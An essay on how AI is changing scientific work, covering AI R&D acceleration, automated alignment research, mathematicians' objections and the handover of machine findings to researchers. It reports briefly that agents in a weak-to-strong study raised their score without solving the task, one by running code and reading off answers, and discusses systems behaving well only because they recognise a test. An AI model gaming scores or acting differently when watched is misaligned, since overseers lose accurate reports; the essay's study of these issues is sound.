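The evidence so far best supports the explanation in the last row. The leading score on unpublished physics calculations rose from about 60% to 98% within a few months, and in November a model helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. In ULTRADISCOVERY, the two newest systems made about twice as many findings as the other models, though they also benefited from their developers' own scaffolds. These results weaken the claim that the obstacles are built into how models are currently made. The explanation in the first row has some support too, since the models that Hall and Myers tested in political science were better at designing studies than at choosing questions.

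Some of the remedies Bisht and colleagues propose would also make checking easier. They recommend training models on scientific simulations that act as verifiers, and keeping a public register of AI-generated hypotheses so that failures can be used as training data. They doubt that scaffolds can do much, partly because of the comparison by Ríos-García and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Bisht paper. They argue that a critic can only reorder ideas the base model has already produced. That is true of a critic that only ranks a fixed list, but an experiment adds information, and the base model may respond to it with an idea that was not on the list.

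### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good test of the verifier account because much of it consists of changing a program, running it and reading a score. If easy verification drives progress, AI should speed up this research before most other kinds.

TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), measures how well a model chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so differences in programming skill matter less. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt among 24 human experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43% as much computing for its experiments to make the same progress. Model efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models would have matched the best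 experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

This looks much better than the 38% of cases in which Kanke's agents ranked the judges' favourite experiment first, but the tasks differ in an important way. In TasteVal, the model gets a score after each experiment that shows whether it is getting closer to the target, whereas Kanke's agents had to rank experiments before seeing any outcomes. Choosing the next step towards a known target is a real research skill, but it is easier to learn than choosing the target.

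The most detailed study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

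The estimate is rough enough that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An index that combines many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

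METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company's models are clearly not improving 12 times faster, perhaps because a quickly written experiment still has to wait for computing time and may find nothing.

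AI research is speeding up, as the verifier account predicts, but METR's evidence is weakest on progress in theory. Its index consists of tasks with gradable answers, so a better explanation of why a training method works would raise the index only if it also led to a better model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

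### Seven times faster, but why?

A second set of data is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts unseen text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data for METR. The data cover 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year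 afterwards.

The bend in the curve could come from AI doing AI research or, more ordinarily, from a backlog of human research. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in gw's *Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, in about March 2026, two years of human research took effect at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time in much the same way. If the backlog explanation is right, the acceleration would not continue for long. The data published so far can't distinguish the two explanations, because a backlog and a lasting acceleration look alike over ten months.

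A loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that models become useful seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model learns later from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break in the trend. METR researchers hypothesize that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

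Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That makes it a regularity, like Kepler's rule. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from a "simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of text. AI is one of the fastest-moving fields of research, and it has come a long way through measurement with relatively little theory.

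### Many trials without a theory

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far trials alone can go in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They had Claude agents work on a problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It comes with a convenient score:

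(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 90% if it learned from correct labels. If it gets 81% after learning from the teacher's labels, the score is 21/30, or 0.7. Two human researchers spent a week refining known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

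The method worked less well elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on a coding task, and it made no significant difference on one of Anthropic's production models. Nobody had a theory of why the method worked, so nobody could predict where it would fail. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. In the coding task, for example, one agent ran the code and read off the answer instead of learning from the teacher.

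The agents also tended to settle on similar ideas, as expected from the 12-model experiment. Giving each agent a different starting point helped, which is mild evidence that a scaffold can reduce convergence.

Technology has often advanced before theory in this way. Engineers improved the steam engine for more than a century before Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that temperature limits its efficiency. In modern terms, an engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and releases heat at 20 °C can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. Carnot's result let later engineers see that better machinery could not raise efficiency above this limit, and that they should use hotter steam.

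Fast progress therefore doesn't require theory as long as trials take few resources and the score measures what people want. Without a theory, though, progress becomes slower and riskier when trials need more resources, or when a method has to work in conditions nobody has tried. More trials also don't guarantee more discoveries. METR's Thomas Kwa published an estimate of AI's effect on research, and one reader commented that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. This suggests that their progress was limited by a lack of good ideas, which faster testing didn't fix.

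METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR considered a lack of theory as a possible bottleneck.

### Safety questions that no experiment can settle

The difference between easy and difficult checks has practical consequences for AI safety. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. One empirical question is whether a monitoring program catches agents that researchers have instructed to misbehave, which they can answer by running the program and counting the agents it catches.

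Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than empirical research, because people have less reliable ways of evaluating it. It would therefore be hard to train a model to do it, and people could not be sure that the model's work was good. One conceptual question is whether good behaviour in tests predicts how a system would behave if it had a real chance to escape human control. Nobody can safely run that experiment, and a system may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test.

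The weak-to-strong problem involves both empirical and conceptual questions. The agents' score of 0.97 is an empirical result. Whether it is informative about people supervising a far more capable system is a conceptual question, because the researchers could measure the student against correct answers, which nobody would have in the real case.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research proposals in AI safety. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark uses only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

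With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The contrast with TasteVal fits the verifier account, under which models should beat experts where experiments return a score and do worse than experts where only human judgement is available. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 is the older of the two models, and agreement with researchers doesn't establish that a model is right.

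If empirical research speeds up and conceptual research does not, AI systems will become more capable before people understand what the safety tests mean. Suppose a conceptual question takes human researchers four years to settle. If AI capabilities improve at twice the old pace, they will advance as much in that time as they used to in eight years. Developers would have better monitors and higher safety scores, but they might not know whether the monitors would still work, or the scores still hold, for a system much more capable than the ones they had tested. Automated empirical work could even make the problem harder to notice, because a long list of good scores is reassuring.

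One reply is that people have checked conceptual work in other ways for centuries. Galileo argued against the idea that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a heavy stone tied to a light one. If the idea were true, the light stone would slow the heavy one, yet the pair would fall faster than the heavy stone alone because together they weigh more. The contradiction refutes the idea without an experiment. Critics can likewise look for contradictions and counterexamples in an argument about AI, break it into smaller steps, or work out consequences that an experiment could test. Carlsmith himself thinks that automated empirical research could help with conceptual research, for example by giving people better tools for overseeing models and understanding their reasoning.

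The reply is right that the line between the two kinds of research can move, because a conceptual claim becomes easier to check once someone turns it into a measurable prediction. But arguments about future AI systems often contain no contradiction as clear as the one Galileo found, and experts who read the same argument may still disagree. AI critics might help if people can tell which ones are reliable. Researchers could test a critic by planting known errors in sound arguments and counting how many it finds, although the errors that mislead experts may be subtler than any that researchers think to plant.

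## Should explanation stay with humans even if machines can do it?

Even if machines become better than people at every part of science, people have good reason to keep the ability to understand and challenge scientific explanations, and the authority to decide which questions matter. They don't have to write the explanations themselves. The more common reason for leaving explanation to people is that machines do it badly, but this reason is weaker because it stops applying as machines improve.

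### A reason that expires and one that may not

The common reason for leaving explanation to humans is that machines make too many mistakes, and for now it still has some force. Experts supported only about 58% of the interpretive statements they checked in Kosmos's reports, so somebody has to catch the rest. But people were once employed to calculate astronomical tables by hand for the same kind of reason, which disappeared when computers could do the sums faster and with fewer mistakes.

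In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) warns his fellow mathematicians not to build their profession on any advantage they still have over AI. He thinks AI is arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and writing clear expositions, but that universities adapt much more slowly than models improve. He writes that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that they now settle major open questions. A doctoral student who picks a speciality because machines are bad at it may find that they have become good at it before the degree is over.

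A car can take you across town faster than you can run, but it can't make you fit. Similarly, if one purpose of science is for people to understand the world, a machine that does all the science for us leaves that purpose unfulfilled, however good the machine is.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, build a full argument on this idea. They assume that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so that nothing depends on its present flaws. The argument has three premises:

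1. One indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values.
2. Correct answers do not achieve this aim by themselves. Someone can know that a theorem is true because a reliable source said so, but to understand it they have to grasp the reasons.
3. The facts don't determine which questions are worth asking or what a finding means for people. Both depend on values, which people form and revise by deliberating with one another.

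From these premises they conclude that researchers may hand a task to AI only if two conditions are met. Scientists, as a community, must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results without the machine's help, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

"Shared" means that the community's members together understand everything, even if no single person does. "Lasting" means that each generation passes the ability to understand it on to the next, so an archive of results that nobody can follow would not count.

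The argument depends mostly on its first premise, for which Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. It is also useful, because people who understand a system can predict, diagnose and correct its failures. Finally, a society can govern itself only if it understands what is done in its name well enough to contest it.

The test is about who understands and judges an explanation, so it leaves open who produces one. For example, Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the paper's test, which she adopted with minor changes. By her own standard, this is acceptable if she and Mohseni can defend the wording, and their replies to five objections suggest that they can.

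Heidari and Mohseni are stricter about interpretation. They write that if AI interprets the results, the community has testimony instead of understanding, so researchers should form their own interpretation before asking a machine. The claim about testimony seems too strong. Almost everyone who understands why Kepler's rule holds learned Newton's derivation from a book or a teacher, and came to understand it by working through the steps. Heidari and Mohseni accept elsewhere that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, and they present interpreting the results first as good practice, not as a requirement.

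### A cure that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system finds a drug for a type of cancer. In a trial, 300 of the 500 patients who take it recover, compared with 100 of the 500 who don't. No one knows why the drug works. Should doctors wait for an explanation?

Heidari and Mohseni say doctors need not wait for a full explanation of a drug before using it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a complete account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder on the same basis. Under Heidari and Mohseni's proposal, such a drug would enter the scientific record as a "verified" finding, meaning that accepted methods have confirmed it. It would become an "understood" finding only once members of the scientific community could explain, defend and contest it. Later papers that rely on the finding would have to mention its status, so that the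 missing explanation isn't forgotten.

Four versions of the case show how the two parts of the test come apart:

| Version | Can people explain and contest the claim? | Do people decide what matters? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works, and nobody knows why | No | Yes |
| An AI system writes an explanation, and biologists learn to defend it | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system writes an explanation that only other AI systems can follow | No | Yes |
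| Biologists understand the drug, but an AI system alone chose which disease to treat | Yes | No |

Only the second version, in which a machine wrote the explanation, passes both parts. In the first and third, doctors could use the drug, but researchers would still have work to do on the explanation. The fourth fails even though the science is complete.

Lithium also shows why an explanation is useful even when a treatment already works. Psychiatrists don't fully know how it steadies a patient's mood, but they know that the kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium. When a patient becomes dehydrated or eats far less salt, the kidneys retain more of both, and the amount of lithium in the blood can become poisonous. A trial in which everyone ate and drank normally might never have revealed this. A partial explanation can therefore help prevent poisoning even if it doesn't explain how the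 drug steadies mood. Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, and those on which many other findings depend.

They acknowledge that this has a cost. Money spent explaining a drug that already works can't go towards finding the next one. In a small field the sums are modest. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the entire academic research community in US mathematics at roughly 8,000 people. In medicine the sums would be much larger, and some people would die for lack of drugs that the money could have helped find.

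In emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers delegate both experiments and interpretation to AI without having to understand the results themselves. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the exception, and the results must get priority for explanation later. This works well for a new pandemic, which is rare and has a recognisable beginning. It is harder to apply to cancer, which kills about ten million people every year. Counting cancer as exceptional would extend the exception to much of medical research, but if it is excluded, patients could reasonably ask why their lives matter less than those lost in a pandemic.

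### When prediction is enough

Some people think science doesn't need understanding at all, as long as it predicts well and produces things that work. AlphaFold is their best example. According to *The Death Of The Scientist* (Walker, 2025), this Google DeepMind system learned from more than 150,000 measured protein structures and can now predict more than 200 million. It doesn't explain the physics of folding or the path a protein takes to its final shape, but a biologist who only wants to know where a drug might attach often doesn't need either explanation.

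People who care only about useful predictions still have a reason to want theories. Walker, an astrobiologist, notes that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and AlphaFold would need data that doesn't exist to study proteins made from those. A theory of folding might cover them, as Newton's theory of gravity covered the moons of Jupiter.

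People who value understanding for its usefulness have less reason to want humans to hold the theories. If a machine worked out how proteins fold and applied its theory to amino acids found in meteorites, they would have everything they wanted. The usefulness of understanding is therefore a reason to have an explanation somewhere, but we need a further argument for why humans should be the ones who understand it.

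One such argument is that someone has to notice when the machine is wrong. A system that has passed every test so far may still fail in a new domain or pursue aims its users don't share. A second AI system could check the first, but it may miss the same errors, as the similar hypotheses from 12 models suggest. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this argument would be somewhat weaker if people could confirm independently that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims. It is therefore partly an argument about ability, and it too may stop applying.

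If machines could explain their findings, the remaining reason for humans to do so would be the value of understanding, both in itself and as part of self-government. Heidari and Mohseni ask us to imagine an oracle that always answers correctly but never says why. People would have vaccines and proofs, but nobody could explain them or continue the work if the oracle stopped answering. Someone who feels that this world lacks only a backup in case the oracle breaks has rejected the premise that understanding is valuable in itself, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

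A better objection is that science already resembles this world. Few physicists can derive every result their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. But another person usually has the missing understanding and can answer questions about it. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less reassuring, because although Levent Alpöge chose the analogy it follows, Claude contributed ideas that other mathematicians have yet to absorb.

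### What are mathematicians trying to do?

A dispute about the purpose of mathematics began on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) argued that AI companies harm mathematics by racing to solve its famous problems. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

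The declaration's central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without a new insight, so a solution was a reliable sign that understanding had grown. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the argument until, ideally, it reached a textbook. A machine can now supply the solution before any person has the insight, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. The medallists also fear that a flood of solutions will damage how students develop skills and how mathematicians pass ideas to one another. They are concerned with who understands mathematics, and they don't deny that AI can solve major problems or help people study the subject.

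Mathematicians valued understanding before machines beat them at proofs. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces the idea to the Fields medallist William Thurston, who in 1994 replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) stated the same goal in June, three months before the declaration.

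But not all mathematicians share this view. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. Litt also finds no consensus about the goals of mathematics. An argument from the purpose of a field is only as strong as the agreement about that purpose. Heidari and Mohseni's version of the argument is safer than the declaration's because they call understanding one indispensable aim of science, which leaves room for others.

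Gowers does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number n above 2, no two positive nth powers add up to another. He started with cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
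| Differences of the differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Once more | 6, 6 |

He found that repeatedly taking differences between successive nth powers always leads to a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better.

The story supports the medallists' view of learning but weakens one of their worries. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but the young Gowers didn't know that, so he still learned from working on the problem. A problem can therefore still train a student after a machine has solved it, if the student is willing to work on it without looking up the answer. The machine does remove the chance to be first, which motivates many researchers.

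### Four replies to the medallists

András Juhász of Oxford objects to those who want to ban AI from mathematics or reserve certain problems for people. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he compares them to cancer researchers who could have a cure within weeks but prefer the understanding they would gain from years of experiments, and to a coachman who, on seeing the first cars, insists that the point of travel is the journey. He argues that if the reserved problems matter to the public, delay does harm, and if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay for work on them.

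This is a strong argument against a ban, but it has less force against the declaration, which isn't a call for one. It also rests on the assumption that a problem's importance lies wholly in its answer, whereas an unsolved problem can also matter for the methods people develop while working on it. Whether mathematics is more like the coachman's trade or like running depends on how much of its value comes from those methods, and how much of that value people could also get by studying a machine's proof. Juhász thinks they could get a good deal of it if the proof is readable, but so far the Riemann proof mostly isn't readable.

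In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can completely absorb. However, different people did understand different parts of that proof, whereas there may be nobody who has understood any part of a machine's proof.

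The other reply, by M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich, is more uncomfortable for the medallists. He argues that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of their papers, so they can hardly blame machines for producing results efficiently. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems without ever learning to understand them.

In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) disputes the medallists' claim that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology. He thinks it depends more on how mathematicians adapt. Nothing prevents them from giving jobs and promotions to people who explain what a machine has proved, and someone may well find ways to use AI to teach mathematical understanding. Cowen and the medallists want much the same thing but differ over who should act. Universities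 control their own promotions, so they could adopt his remedy now, but it can't stop companies from releasing results faster than people can explain them.

### Choosing the questions

Doğan's and Cowen's suggestions would weaken the medallists' case only if that case rested on ability. Litt imagines a machine that understands its theorems, explains them beautifully and has good taste in questions. He still sees a need for human mathematicians, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce human understanding.

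Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly says that AI can help people explore which mathematics is worthwhile but can't decide what matters to them. He calls this point categorical, meaning that it holds however clever the machine is. Mathematicians who now value proofs less are therefore not changing their standards unfairly, just as jewellers would not be if they lowered the price of gold after someone learned to make it cheaply.

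Heidari and Mohseni argue that even a machine that knew people's values perfectly could not choose a research agenda on their behalf. If an AI system could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner would still not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from the citizens' choice. In the same way, they argue, a research agenda gets its authority from the people who debated it. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, and conclude that the debate should become more inclusive.

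The comparison works for priorities, such as whether to study malaria or baldness, but not for truth, because a vote can't make a theory correct. Yet Heidari and Mohseni also want researchers to keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Their best reason is that machines need an independent check, but that need may weaken as machines become more trustworthy. People would still have the authority to decide what matters. The case for having people judge explanations is therefore stronger for importance than for accuracy, where it may be temporary.

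### Discovery without a scientist

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can make a discovery at all. Many say machines lack the mental capacities a discoverer needs, namely competence in the field, awareness of one's own strengths and limits, and broad knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman reply in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that these capacities usually accompany human discoveries but aren't essential to discovery.

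Duede and Friedman's main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967 was a second-year doctoral student monitoring the output of a new radio telescope. She noticed a regular series of bursts from one patch of sky and kept collecting data, although she could not explain them. Others helped establish that she had found a pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. Duede and Friedman argue that if discovery required deep expertise, we would have to deny that she discovered it, which they consider absurd.

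They propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know or bridges one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap. Their example of an AI system bridging one is a program that searched for better rules for packing items into bins when the packer doesn't know what will arrive next. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. Suppose two bins have 5 and 8 units of space left, and an item of size 4 arrives. The standard rule chooses the first bin and leaves 1 unit of space, which is wasted if no item is that small. After about a million cycles of writing and scoring rules, the system produced a rule nobody had considered before, which packs tightly but tends to avoid leaving such small spaces.

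The pulsar example is less clear than Duede and Friedman suggest. Bell Burnell had helped to build the telescope and had learned to recognise interference, so she had the relevant competence. The farmers who dug up China's Terracotta Army in 1974 while making a well are also a problem for their definition. Duede and Friedman don't count this as a discovery because it was an accident that didn't "succeed" in revealing a gap. But if success requires someone to be looking, or at least to recognise that something is odd, then the definition again depends on some mental capacity.

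Still, the definition helps with the dispute over the enzyme system ART. Critics said the real discovery would be working out what the system does. On Duede and Friedman's account, finding the unexplained repeats was already a discovery because it revealed a gap, and explaining them would be another discovery.

Their view covers only the production of discoveries. They say that crediting a machine with a discovery doesn't make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes. Duede can therefore defend AI discovery and, in his essay with De Toffoli, call the Riemann proof an empty triumph without contradiction, because a machine can find something that people have yet to understand. Heidari and Mohseni could agree, since their test applies to what happens after the discovery.

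Some scientists told Duede and Friedman that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, but the case of Ignaz Semmelweis suggests otherwise. In the 1840s he discovered that hand-washing prevented deadly fevers in a maternity ward, although most of his colleagues rejected his findings. Standing matters more when someone has to answer for a claim. A scientist who misleads colleagues can lose a job or a reputation, and a language model has neither. For now, this is a reason to make a named person responsible for each conclusion, whoever or whatever reached it first.

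### Could a machine do the understanding?

If science aims at understanding and machines can understand, perhaps people aren't needed to achieve that aim. Krenn and colleagues left this possibility open in 2022. They described an "agent of understanding", which did not yet exist, as the route to a true artificial scientist.

Heidari and Mohseni consider the possibility that AI systems become full members of the scientific community. They don't rule this out, and note that communities have changed their membership rules before. But they argue that the machines' understanding would not count towards the aim they defend, because understanding serves human ends only when people have it.

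This reply is partly true by definition, since "human" is already in the first premise. Its underlying argument is that people can't contest what is done on their behalf if they don't understand it. That is convincing for medicine, energy or AI itself, where decisions affect everyone, but less so for a question such as why the primes are distributed as they are. Nobody's self-government is at stake there, and the case for human explanation rests on the value of understanding for its own sake.

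The disagreement may also matter less often than it appears. If a machine could teach its theories, as Krenn and Champion's later test requires, people would understand them too. The two views lead to different verdicts only when a theory is too complicated for people to learn, however good the teacher. Heidari and Mohseni would call such a theory potential progress, while someone who accepts that machines can understand could call it progress already.

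People can also be wrong about what they understand. In a 2024 *Nature* article cited by Heidari and Mohseni, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI tools can create illusions of understanding. One is the illusion of explanatory depth. When researchers asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, most rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work. A scientist who has read a fluent explanation from an AI system may similarly overestimate their understanding until they try to explain it themselves.

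Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, and they may think a tool is neutral when it reflects the views in its training data. Both illusions mainly threaten judgment, and a field that relies on similar models is more exposed to them.

Their warning matters for any argument that people should possess explanations, because feeling that they understand something doesn't show that they do. Heidari and Mohseni propose testing understanding where science already tests it, for example in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. In these settings, researchers must be able to defend their work without the machine, however they produced it.

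### Living on crumbs

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000, is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Genetic therapy has created "metahumans", whose minds are far beyond ours, and no human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work by studying translations of papers, taking apart devices and observing laboratories from a distance. The editorial defends this work and points out that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

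In this world, interpretation is the only part of science that people still do. But they would fail both parts of Heidari and Mohseni's test, because they can explain only some of what the metahumans have found, cannot contest it, and have no say in which questions the metahumans pursue. Reserving explanation for people is therefore not enough. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) rejects a similar future for his own field, in which mathematicians would only find uses and explanations for billions of machine-made theorems.

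Chiang's interpreters are also handicapped because the metahumans have little interest in teaching them. People can ask an AI system to explain a result again, more simply or with an example, as often as they like. This is an advantage as long as they have kept enough skill to recognise when the explanation is wrong.

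## How is work handed from machine to researcher, and what does the handover cost?

A machine usually hands over a design, a set of results or a draft paper. A researcher then has to find out whether it is right, why it works and how far it applies. AI has made the machine's part so fast that the researcher's part often takes longer, but few projects have recorded how many hours researchers spend on it.

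### Melvin and the ten-dimensional outlier

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a student at the University of Vienna, wanted to produce a particular entangled state of three photons. Each photon's light can be twisted in three ways, labelled 0, 1 and 2, and in this state the three photons always agree:

|ψ⟩ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* recounts that Krenn and his fellow students wanted to produce a state in which, if a measurement gives 2 for one photon, it will also give 2 for the others. They spent months at a blackboard without finding an arrangement of optical parts that would produce it. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, left it running overnight and had a design in the morning.

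*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes Melvin, which is a search program, not a language model. People gave it a toolbox of standard parts, two crystals that emit pairs of photons, and criteria for an interesting state. Melvin placed parts at random, calculated the resulting state, and reported any arrangement that met the criteria. Out of about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, it found 51 that produce different kinds of entanglement, in about 150 hours on a laptop.

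The system produced a plan of parts without explaining it, so the physicists had to work out what each part was for. In 50 of the 51 designs, one of the four photon paths never mixed with the others. This turned out to be useful because a single crystal sometimes emits both photon pairs, and keeping one path separate stops these unwanted events from triggering all four detectors. Some designs used a beam splitter to discard half the light because the available parts didn't include a filter.

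Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design for the three-photon state was asymmetrical, although the state is symmetrical, and suspected that some bias had kept the group from finding the design. The search had taken about five hours of processor time. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that getting the experiment to work took more than three years.

The general idea came from a different design. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) describes a search that took about 50,000 processor hours and produced 21 patterns of entanglement. Each crystal emitted pairs entangled in three dimensions, meaning that three values were linked. The natural limit therefore seemed to be 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but one design reached ten.

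When the physicists analysed this design, they found a technique that was not in the toolbox and that they had not known about, although Zou, Wang and Mandel had published it in 1991. In this technique, two crystals can each send a photon into the same path, so nothing about that photon reveals which crystal it came from. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) reduced the idea to examples that a reader can check by hand.

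One example has four crystals and four paths. Crystal 1 sends a pair of photons into paths a and c, crystal 2 into b and d, crystal 3 into c and d, and crystal 4 into a and b. The first two crystals emit horizontally polarised photons and the other two vertically polarised ones. If two different crystals fire, the paths receive these numbers of photons:

| Crystals that fire | a | b | c | d | Do all four detectors click? |
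|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, all horizontal |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, all vertical |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

If all four detectors click, either crystals 1 and 2 each emitted a photon pair or crystals 3 and 4 did, and there is no way to tell which. The photons are therefore in an entangled superposition of "all horizontal" and "all vertical", although no crystal emitted an entangled pair.

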